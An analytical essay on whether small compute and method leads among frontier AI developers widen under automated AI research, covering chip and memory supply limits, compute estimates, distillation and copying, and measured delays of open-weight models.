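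But this is an average, and the recent figure could be higher. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last nine points, the recent figure would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite an Anthropic test of research decisions, in which the company's 2025 models beat human researchers half the time and Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026.

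The threshold is uncertain as well. In one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in inputs, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the estimated gain. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the feedback still falls short, and it predates METR's report that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. That doubling doesn't show that the feedback is now strong enough, because AI can speed up progress without the acceleration sustaining itself.

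Crossing the threshold might also produce only a *growth spurt*. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI is good at improving only one. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total compute needed falls from 100 units to 55, and overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. If AI makes it a thousand times as efficient, the total is still just above 50 units. Overall efficiency can't more than double until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, as in making models cheaper to run, and less with the basic design of models.

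METR found a similar pattern in a contest to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as fast as possible. AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. On a task like this, a developer gains almost nothing by running 20% more agents beyond that point. Better agents could get further, though, so a lead in agent quality may matter more here than a lead in chips.

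The gap could also grow in some areas but not in others. AI that is very good at optimising code might speed up further research on code optimisation without getting much better at work whose results are hard to check. Two developers could then be far apart in software and mathematics but close together in much of the rest of the economy.

### What a ceiling does to a lead

If both developers reach the same limit on how good software can get, the follower eventually catches up in methods, and only the difference in compute remains. Until then, the size of the gap depends mostly on r. The table gives the ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's, again with a 20% compute edge and a λ of 0.5. It assumes that both start with the same methods, that the ceiling is 30 doublings (a factor of a billion) above them, and that r falls in equal steps to zero, as in Forethought's model. It also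 assumes that the leader's efficiency initially doubles about once a month and that neither developer copies the other or gets more chips.

| r at the start | Largest ratio | When it occurs | Ratio after two years | Ratio after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.18 | month 19 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| 1.2 | 1.75 | month 11 | 1.43 | 1.19 |
| 3 | about 400 | month 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If r is 0.6, the follower never falls far behind, which supports the view that developers stay close. At 1.2, Forethought's central value, the leader's methods are at one point 75% more efficient than the follower's, and its effective compute is just over twice as large. That is a real commercial advantage, but it shrinks long before either developer nears the ceiling, because the leader is already facing harder problems. Only values of r well above 1 support the claim that a small edge becomes overwhelming. Several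 published ranges include such values, but Eth and Davidson's range for a fixed stock of chips doesn't.

Measuring the follower's delay in time gives almost the opposite result. With an r of 3, the follower is only 13 days behind when the gap is widest. The ratio stays above 100 for about two weeks and is back to 2 within four weeks of its peak. With an r of 1.2, the follower is more than five months behind after five years, although its methods are by then almost as good as the leader's.

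The 400-fold gap is also hard to take literally. It requires efficiency to double in less than a day and a half. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that a large training run can now take three months or more. AI might shorten these runs or improve models without retraining them. But if each new model still took even a few weeks to train, a leader 13 days ahead might not have finished one more generation than its rival.

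The two developers might also have different ceilings. In the extreme case where methods stop helping once they need more compute than a developer has, each developer's ceiling depends on its chips. The follower then never catches up in software unless it gets more chips.

Even with a shared ceiling, the leader could make its advantage last by getting more chips before the follower caught up. If it went from 1.2 times the follower's compute to twice as much in that time, its effective compute would still be twice the follower's once their methods were equally good. But two weeks is very little time to buy and install hardware, however large the software gap. A smaller gap that lasted two years might help the leader more, provided there were chips to buy.

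## Whether a shared chip supply keeps rivals level

In late 2026 there are few spare chips to buy. The leading developers all depend on the same handful of manufacturers, which can't expand quickly. People who expect leads to stay small cite this shortage, because a developer whose models suddenly improve can't order twice as many chips to pull far ahead. But the shortage also prevents a developer that has fallen behind from buying more chips to catch up.

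### What is scarce, and for how long

Several companies help make each AI chip. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the advanced ones. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep it working. Almost all of this memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Packaging then joins the processor and its memory into one unit, mostly with a TSMC process called CoWoS. The chips also need a data centre, which has to be built and supplied with electricity.

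Chip packaging, advanced manufacturing capacity and power all ran short in 2026. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called capacity for CoWoS, the company's advanced chip packaging, "extremely tight" in July. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that CoWoS was still short in the third quarter, as was capacity for TSMC's most advanced manufacturing processes. *The great compute crunch* (Tech Brew, 2026) reports that the head of a cloud company said in the spring that all the power available through 2026 was already taken.

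The memory shortage may be the hardest to relieve. Until recently, manufacturers could make more AI hardware by making less of something else. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a spring 2026 essay from Second Thoughts, cites an analyst's forecast that AI would use more than half of the world's DRAM memory capacity in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Going from half to 69% would give AI 38% more memory, and taking the rest would add only another 45%. After that, AI's memory supply could grow only as fast as total memory production.

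Chip production expands slowly. According to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), TSMC plans to raise CoWoS packaging output from about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028, and packaging is likely to remain a bottleneck at least until then. The machines for a new packaging line take at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, 2026), and a new chip factory takes years to build.

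These plans look modest compared with recent growth. According to Second Thoughts, the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year. If CoWoS output takes two years to double, it grows by 41% a year. To keep total compute growing at the old rate in the long run, computing power per wafer would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year. Intel and other packaging companies can do some of the packaging, but compute growth will probably slow.

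Some developers get much of their compute from chips that Nvidia didn't design. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly in chips of its own design. It also assumes that Amazon's Trainium chips made up about half of Anthropic's capacity, measured by power. In July 2026 Anthropic agreed to buy up to two gigawatts of AMD capacity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). But TSMC makes Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips too, so switching designers mostly just changes a developer's place in the queue for TSMC's output. A deal like the one described in The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* would avoid TSMC's factories, but not the memory shortage.

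### How large the real edges are

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, with their uncertainty, in H100 equivalents. The last column is OpenAI's middle estimate divided by each rival's.

| Developer | Middle estimate | 90% range | OpenAI's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 1.10 |
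| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 1.46 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 1.75 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 2.83 |
| Leading Chinese developers | no comparable estimate | | |

The first developer had almost three times as much compute as the fifth, so real leads can be far larger than the 20% in the opening example.

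Even the best-documented of these edges is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives several ways to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI had 36% more electrical power (1.9 gigawatts against 1.4), but it spent 140% more on cloud compute over the whole year ($16.3 billion against $6.8 billion). The two measures may differ because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. The power figure for Anthropic also comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which isn't a neutral source.

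It is also unclear whether to count the chips that cloud companies use to run some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, since the developers may not be able to move those chips to research. Epoch AI thinks this choice could change its estimates by 10 to 25%.

There is much less evidence about Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American developers so far, but Epoch AI believes the five in the table had the most compute in the world. If so, even the largest Chinese developer had less than SpaceXAI. Second Thoughts says many Chinese data centres contain smuggled chips, which makes an accurate count unlikely.

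### What a limit on supply does to an edge

A limit on chip production slows every developer's growth. It also puts the follower more months behind, as a shortage of experiments does, because the follower's delay grows as both developers take longer.

The limit also makes it harder for a leader to turn new revenue into new chips. Anthropic, whose revenue grew very fast, is a good example. *Anthropic更新招股书* (Lü Qian, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's amended listing documents, puts its compute and infrastructure commitments at $895.4 billion. Only $69.8 billion of this, or about 8%, falls due in the twelve months to September 2027, and only half falls due by the end of 2030. Most of the computing power Anthropic has agreed to pay for will therefore arrive too late to help with research in 2027.

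The delay between earning more revenue and getting more chips is the best argument that small leads stay small. A company with better models can earn more revenue and buy more chips, which could turn a temporary head start into a lasting compute advantage. This is one of the economic feedbacks RAND has in mind when it describes a decisive economic advantage. But if the chips take years to arrive, rivals have years to respond.

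But slow growth also preserves any existing edge. Suppose the leader has 120 units of compute and the follower has 100. The table shows the leader's edge a year later, depending on how the two divide the new chips and how fast their combined compute grows.

| Division of the new chips | Edge if combined compute triples | Edge if combined compute grows 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to the leader | 1.39 | 1.28 |
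| In proportion to existing compute | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Equal shares | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| 60% to the follower | 0.81 | 1.02 |

When the chip supply grows slowly, a compute lead is harder to gain or lose because older chips remain a larger share of each rival's total. If the rivals' combined compute triples in a year, a follower that gets 60% of the new chips ends the year 23% ahead. If it grows by 40%, the same follower with the same share of new chips ends the year 2% behind.

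Developers' own plans suggest that the industry is moving from the first case towards the second. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint*, puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028. That is growth of 3.6-fold in the first year, 1.9-fold in the second and about 1.6-fold in the third. OpenAI's capacity tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, but its target of 30 gigawatts by 2030 implies growth of only 1.7- to 2-fold a year. (Newer chips do more with each watt, so compute will grow faster than these figures.)

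If compute ratios froze at their end-of-2025 levels, DeepMind would stay nearly level with OpenAI, while SpaceXAI would fall further behind with every year of OpenAI's progress. This assumes that all five companies fully automate their research, start with the same methods, copy nothing from one another and give research the same share of their chips. With λ at 0.5, DeepMind would need 12.6 months to make the progress OpenAI makes in 12, Anthropic 14.5, Meta about 16 and SpaceXAI about 20.

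### Research moves faster than factories

In the earlier calculation with a ceiling on software, the gap in methods was widest after 11 months with returns to research of 1.2, and after five months with returns of 3. A packaging company that ordered machines on the first day of such an acceleration would wait at least seven months for them. It would then have to install the machines and make the chips before anyone could put those chips in a data centre. Nearly all the hardware ordered in response to the acceleration would arrive after the gap had started to close. Better chip designs from AI systems would help little at first, since TSMC would still have to make the chips in the same factories.

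In a burst of that length, the new chips that matter are those developers contracted for a year or two earlier, because any contracted for during the burst would arrive too late. OpenAI may have an advantage. Second Thoughts cites an estimate from the spring of 2026 that OpenAI had contracted for twice as much future data-centre capacity as Anthropic, and OpenAI's executives say these deals already put them ahead of competitors. Anthropic has since signed many contracts of its own.

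Chips that already exist can change hands much faster. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent capacity in its Colossus data centres to Anthropic, and the handover took place over May and June, according to SpaceX's listing documents, as quoted by Willison (2026). The leading developers also use only a minority of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* gives a best guess that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million by then. To double its compute, OpenAI would have needed to rent the equivalent of about 13% of what Nvidia had sold.

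TSMC's output limits the world's total compute, but not any one developer's share of it. A leader could double its share within a few months if the owners of existing chips agreed to rent them out.

### Buying a larger share

The chip shortage hasn't stopped Anthropic from gaining on OpenAI in compute spending. OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025. For 2026, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months, and if its fourth quarter is no smaller than its third, it will spend at least $28.7 billion over the year. The ratio would then be about 1.7 or less. The gap in chips may have narrowed less than the gap in spending, because Anthropic paid extra to get compute quickly.

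Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The research firm Sacra calculates that revenue fell from 2.08 to 1.72 times compute spending, a decline that Anthropic attributes mainly to $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute. About $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations also contributed to the loss. A company can afford such a quarter if investors expect the chips to pay off later. Sustaining such losses for years would be much harder, particularly against Google and Meta, which can pay for compute from their other businesses.

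Long contracts and advance payments are cheaper ways to gain share, because they help suppliers finance new capacity. Between October 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic signed deals for at least 14.8 gigawatts, worth up to $517 billion over roughly a decade, according to Long Yue's *IPO前的军备竞赛*. Mowshowitz notes that the company has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, which it could offer suppliers. But the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 alone, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), so Anthropic's cash equals less than a fifth of their investment that year. Signing too many contracts is also risky. According to Tech Brew, Amodei thinks it is better to lose customers for a while than to bankrupt the company by overestimating demand.

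Suppliers can also shift capacity between buyers. Amazon's chip division recently got more of TSMC's advanced manufacturing capacity after expanding its designs, according to Chen's September report. Morgan Stanley expects AMD to gain packaging share from Nvidia in 2027 (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). Both changes could benefit Anthropic, which is by far the largest outside customer for Amazon's Trainium chips and has a deal with AMD.

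The biggest obstacle for a leader may be that it rents compute from its competitors. Amazon and Google account for 11 of the 14.8 gigawatts in Anthropic's recent deals, and Google has its own frontier developer. Anthropic also rents Colossus from SpaceX, which has a frontier developer too, and either side can end that agreement with 90 days' notice. At the full price of $1.25 billion a month, the agreement costs $3.75 billion a quarter, equal to 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic's models pulled far ahead, SpaceX could decide that it needed the chips itself.

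Chip owners have a commercial incentive to rent to the leading AI developer, which can probably pay the most for each chip. SpaceX has so far chosen to collect rent rather than refuse. Google also earns money from Anthropic's success, both as a supplier of computing power and as an investor. But a chip owner that expected its customer to end up dominating the industry would have a reason to turn down even a very high offer.

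Some of the promised capacity may never arrive. According to Lü, $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments include termination rights or depend on conditions such as a partner's financing, a finished building or regulatory approval. Anthropic warns investors that partners who can't borrow may delay, shrink or reprice their projects. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company now plans to build its own data centres. That would make it less dependent on landlords, but it would also take years.

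These obstacles make it unlikely that the first company to automate AI research could buy most of the world's AI compute, as Davidson suggests it might. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of that compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so a leader would need several of them to give up the chips they use for their own products and AI research. Doubling its compute lead looks much easier.

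### Research or customers

A developer can also increase its research compute by reallocating chips it already has. If the leader has 120 units of compute and uses 50% for research, its research gets 60 units. A follower with 100 units can match that by using 60% for research. The follower can make that change within weeks, whereas buying 20 more units could take a year.

Total compute is therefore a poor guide to which developer can do more research when the lead is small, but a better one as the lead grows. To match OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2025, Anthropic would have had to spend about 73% of its compute on research instead of the 60% it did. If a developer has half as many chips as a rival that spends half its compute on research, it can match the rival's research compute only by spending all of its own on research, which leaves none for serving customers.

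AI companies find it hard to turn customers away because they would lose so much revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16 billion, and serving customers took under a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill, so it earned more than $5 for every dollar of compute it spent on them. At that average rate, moving a tenth of its compute from customers to research would have cost it nearly $5 billion in half a year. The real loss would be smaller, because a sensible company would drop its least profitable customers first. Parekh quotes The Information's judgement that every server Anthropic switches on sooner for its products "could be wildly profitable".

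Anthropic and OpenAI have both been short of compute. The Information reported that Claude became less reliable in early 2026 because Anthropic's servers couldn't keep up with demand, and Second Thoughts describes several botched attempts to free up capacity that made Anthropic's coding tool worse. OpenAI shut down its video model Sora partly to save compute. O'Shei (2026) notes in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that research also needs more chips as it speeds up.

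A chip shortage strengthens the case for using chips for research rather than to serve customers. A developer normally serves customers partly to earn money for more compute. If $5 billion of extra revenue buys chips that arrive in 2029, it won't help in a research race that may be over in 2027. A developer that expects such a race would do better to use its chips for research now, as long as its investors and lenders accept the lost revenue. If it can rent existing chips quickly, serving customers makes more sense, because the revenue can pay for extra research compute within the same year.

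Moving compute from customers to research may help the follower more, because it usually has more left to move. A leader with 120 units of compute that already uses 80% for research can add at most 24 units by dropping every customer. A follower with 100 units that uses 50% for research can add up to 50, bringing it to 100 and past the leader's current 96. But a follower that is short of money may need its customers more than the leader does.

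### Who benefits from scarcity

Whether scarce chips keep leads small depends mostly on whether the developer with the best methods also has the most compute. If it doesn't, scarcity makes its lead harder to extend. Suppose Anthropic automated its research three months before OpenAI but had only two thirds as many chips. Anthropic couldn't quickly buy enough new hardware to overtake OpenAI in compute, and OpenAI's larger stock would help it catch up. This is the strongest case for the view that leads stay small, though Anthropic might still be able to rent existing chips.

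If the developer with the best methods already has the most compute, chip scarcity protects its lead. Its rivals can't outspend it within the year or so that matters, so it keeps its initial compute edge. Between OpenAI and DeepMind, that edge was probably too small for freezing it to do much harm. Between OpenAI and Meta or SpaceXAI, freezing it would widen the gap, measured in months, every year.

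The argument that a shared chip supply keeps rivals level fails most clearly for China, which doesn't share that supply. American export controls keep Chinese developers from buying the best chips and from importing the equipment to make their own, while American companies compete for everything TSMC can produce. Chip supply therefore limits Chinese developers much more than American ones, which widens the gap between them.

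If the acceleration takes several years, the American developers will have time to sign new contracts and build new data centres, and chips will tend to go to whichever of them has the most revenue and the best credit. That could be the leader in AI research, but Google and Meta can afford more chips without leading. If the acceleration lasts only months, the supply of new chips is practically fixed, and the outcome depends on how many chips each developer already has, how many more it can rent and how many it takes away from its customers.

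## Whether rivals can copy what the leader finds

A follower that can't get more chips can still try to learn what the leader has discovered. The calculations for two developers left out this possibility. AI developers have copied one another for years, so the size of future leads depends on how long copying takes and whether it speeds up when research does.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, asks how developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute could compete. These developers can find better methods faster than the leaders do, reproduce the leaders' methods, or exploit the leaders' models, mostly by training on their outputs. Ho thinks only faster research can put them ahead. The other two approaches mainly help them catch up, though a developer that has caught up needs only one good idea of its own to take the lead.

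Ho doubts that developers with little compute will out-invent the leaders. A shortage of chips pushes them to try risky ideas that save compute, as DeepSeek has done. But testing ideas takes compute too, the richest companies can pay for the best researchers, and notable advances such as reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google. When two developers' compute differs by only 20%, however, either could plausibly have the next important idea first. How long the other stays behind would then depend on how quickly it can copy the idea.

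### How a discovery gets out

Published papers are the simplest way for findings to spread between developers. A paper reaches every developer on the same day, so it can let a follower catch up but gives it no advantage over its rivals. The leader also reads the follower's papers, and it can study the follower's models directly if they are free to download.

Rivals can learn a method from a product even if its developer publishes almost nothing, because once they know that something works, they know where to put their effort. When OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, it showed a graph of performance rising with the amount of computation spent on each answer. In Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Davidson argues that this announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Several other developers had reasoning models within months, some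 using several times less training compute. Ho's other example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release.

Rivals that learn what the leader found still have to make it work. Even a follower that understood a new model perfectly on release day would need to train its own, which Ho estimates would take about three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

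Researchers who change employers can take ideas with them before any product exists, so ideas can spread faster this way. People have left OpenAI for the smaller French developer Mistral, but many more have left universities for companies with far more compute. Ho estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Staff moves probably do more to keep the richest developers level with each other than to help poorer ones catch up.

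A follower benefits most clearly from training on a rival's outputs, which is usually called distillation. The follower sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller models from Alibaba, the compute needed to reach a given score fell several-fold on a test of difficult science questions and by multiple orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. Epoch AI tentatively estimates a several-fold saving across a broad range of abilities, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it. Very small models learn much less from distillation. On a competition mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%.

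American officials consider distillation central to how Chinese developers keep up. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six of these developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from American models since late 2024. The agencies say the extraction significantly shortened development times and reduced costs.

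Moonshot credits its Kimi K3 model's progress to its own changes in architecture. 佘 (2026) points out in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that the company also released a better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. This suggests that Moonshot can do more than copy, but the company could have collected data earlier or got past the defences.

The several-fold saving applies mostly to abilities that the leader's released model already has, so it doesn't necessarily cancel a 20% compute edge, even though it is much larger. Ho adds that broad reasoning ability usually requires large-scale training by trial and error, which distillation can't fully replace. To get beyond the leader's last release, the follower must do its own research at its own speed.

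Unlike other ways of copying, stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gives a rival the whole model at once, possibly before its release. The rival can then run the model as an automated researcher. If the rival has more chips than the victim, it can run more copies and overtake. If it has fewer, it catches up on the day of the theft but then starts to fall behind again, unless it steals the next model too.

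### Using the leader's model to build the next one

Parker Whitfill argues that automated research might even favour the follower. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A rival could then buy access to GPT-8 and use it to train the equivalent of GPT-9. The rival would be ahead without having paid for the research behind GPT-7 or GPT-8. Whitfill guesses that people who expect leads to compound assume OpenAI could ban GPT-8 from helping competitors, and he asks whether anyone has explained how, legally or technically.

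Rivals already pay to use the leaders' models. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) cites a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. Rivals that copy the leader's findings could save a large amount of research compute, since final training runs take only a small share of R&D compute.

The weak point in the argument is that OpenAI has GPT-8 before anyone else. Suppose it finishes GPT-8 in January, starts work on GPT-9 immediately, and releases GPT-8 in April. If GPT-9 takes six months, a rival that starts in April with the same chips and methods finishes three months after OpenAI. To finish at the same time, the rival would have to do six months of research in three, which would take four times as much compute at a λ of 0.5. With 20% more compute, it would still finish about two and a half months late.

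The rival also starts without the methods used to build GPT-8, so it has to learn them or get GPT-8 to rediscover them. This should be quicker than the original research, because GPT-8 is a better researcher than the models that did it, but it still takes some time. A fast follower can therefore stay close but is unlikely to get ahead, unless it uses the money it saved to buy chips and they arrive in time.

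A leader can also make fast following harder. People who replied to Whitfill expect developers to use their best agents internally and sell weaker general models, models very capable in a narrow area, or products the AI made. A developer could also sell its best model but limit how much each customer can use it, since replacing a research staff takes a lot of inference.

Such limits would work better against a rival that wants to use the model for research than against one that wants training data from it. According to Ho, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Claude Opus 5.5's output cost $20 per million tokens in October 2026 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so that many tokens would cost $80,000. Even the 100 billion tokens that Ho thinks MiniMax may have obtained from Claude would cost only $2 million. A thousand researchers who each used as much AI as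 OpenAI's median researcher did in August would spend $600,000 a day. A developer could quite easily notice and refuse a customer spending at that rate. A rival collecting training data can spread its requests over many accounts, and the American agencies say Chinese developers do this through networks of proxies.

### What the leaders keep to themselves

Leading developers were already withholding models and knowledge in 2026. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning so that competitors can't train on it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting parts of METR's report about it, but the company was also about to go public, which gave it other reasons to redact.

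The best evidence on what a private model is worth is a post of September 5, 2026, by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex. In the post, which Liberty reproduces, Sottiaux wrote that Astra had probably been "our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release, and that productivity rose so much that OpenAI brought some plans forward by six months. This is an employee's informal judgement about a product the company had just started selling, and it concerns shipping dates more than research. Still, six months on some projects is longer than most estimates of the whole gap between developers.

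Releasing Astra didn't end the advantage, either. Three days after Sottiaux's post, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the mathematics of fluids. About 10,000 agents produced it using an unreleased model that OpenAI called significantly more capable than Astra. Rivals that had just gained access to one generation were already competing with the next. Liberty asks whether this private lead compounds faster than it diffuses, since each unreleased model could help build the next before competitors catch up with the previous one.

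A developer can stay one model ahead in this way without giving up any sales, because it has each model to itself between finishing and releasing it. The advantage lasts only for that interval unless the developer delays the release. Delaying costs revenue, and it is riskier when a rival is about to release something just as good.

### Better methods against more chips

A 20% compute edge may be weak evidence of who leads if developers differ a lot in how well they use compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured these differences for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and ran a regression to separate the effect of training compute from progress shared by all developers, lasting differences between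 developers, and factors specific to each model.

Compute explained 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, largely because the training compute of the top models grew almost 5,000-fold over the period. Shared progress in methods contributed a factor of 7.5. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute.

The other differences were still much larger than a 20% edge. Among smaller models, the largest gap between developers was 61-fold, between Microsoft and a group of small developers. DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient with its compute as that group, so Microsoft was about 26 times as efficient as DeepSeek. Even within a single developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

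In the regression, ten times as much training compute raises the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer by 0.79. A model that scores 50% would therefore score about 51.6% with 20% more compute, an advantage that a developer could lose through one mediocre training run. The same model would score about 78% with a 41-fold gain in efficiency.

Compute may still matter between close rivals, however. The largest spreads are among small models, and Mertens and colleagues count using stronger models as teachers as part of a company's secret sauce, so some of the efficiency may come from copying. The study also measures only the compute used to train each model. In the argument about compounding, compute matters mainly because companies use it for the research that finds better methods, and the study treats those methods as a separate cause.

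Lasting differences between developers account for 14 to 34% of the variation in scores, depending on which models the sample includes. These differences should have been much smaller if every good method had spread within a few months. Much of what developers knew did spread, as the shared factor of 7.5 shows, but some developers kept an advantage for years.

### How far behind the followers are

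Most measurements of the gap compare closed models, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and finds when a public closed model first scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

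Other estimates vary with the skill and the test. Epoch AI lists several of its own in *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* and *How far behind is open-source AI?* both analyse the general ability of many models.

| Source | Date | Skill | Open models' delay |
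|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Spring 2026 | General, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Spring 2026 | General, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | June 2026 | General | 2 to 3.5 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
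| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months |

These delays are short, considering how little compute many followers have. Ho notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. Suppose a follower had a tenth of the leader's compute, an equally good research staff, and no way of copying. With compute's share of research effort at 0.45 and λ at 0.5, it would take 68% longer to make the same progress, so it would match two years of the leader's research 16 months late. Real followers are much closer than that, so either they copy a lot or they are unusually good at research.

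The trend is less clear. *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates that the delay peaked at almost 10 months around the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has fallen since. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that it was smallest one month later, when DeepSeek released R1. AISI found that the delay in cybersecurity, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had since narrowed. The gap between public and private tests suggests that followers look best on tests they can prepare for. None of the estimates in the table measures skill at AI research.

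In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that AI leads can't last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. But such a gap can also shrink because both systems are nearing the maximum score. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes a "state of perpetual catch-up", in which closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible while open ones learn to do the earlier ones cheaply.

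The capability gap can also grow while the delay stays constant. Epoch AI measured a four-month delay in early 2026, which corresponded to 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress were faster, the same delay would correspond to more points.

All these estimates also compare release dates. If the leader uses a model privately for three months before releasing it and the follower does so for only one, the follower is two months further behind than the release dates suggest. Followers delay releases too, which can make the gap look larger than it is. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro from October 23 but didn't publish the weights until November 4. Raschka counts 64 days from the first closed model with the same score to the publication of the weights, but customers could use K3.1 Pro after 52 days. Release dates probably understate the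 leaders' advantage overall, since the leaders gain the most from keeping a strong model for their own research, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

The lead among closed developers has changed often. By Epoch AI's scores, Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-5 in November 2025, and GPT-5.2 passed it in December. Gemini 3.1 Pro then led for two weeks in February and March 2026, until OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was less than a point behind the best model when it came out in February. The margins in the last three changes were about one point or less, which is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so it is more accurate to call the period a near-tie than a series of leads.

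The autumn was similar. According to Willison, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on Artificial Analysis's main index on October 23, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, and GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and another Claude model each scored 53. By December, Fable 5.2, also a Claude model, led the index that Raschka uses.

No developer has yet turned a brief lead in public models into a lasting one. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about automated AI research, a single company stays months ahead. One of the people behind the scenario has conceded that the race was closer than it assumed, but still expected one company to lead by a couple of months within a few years.

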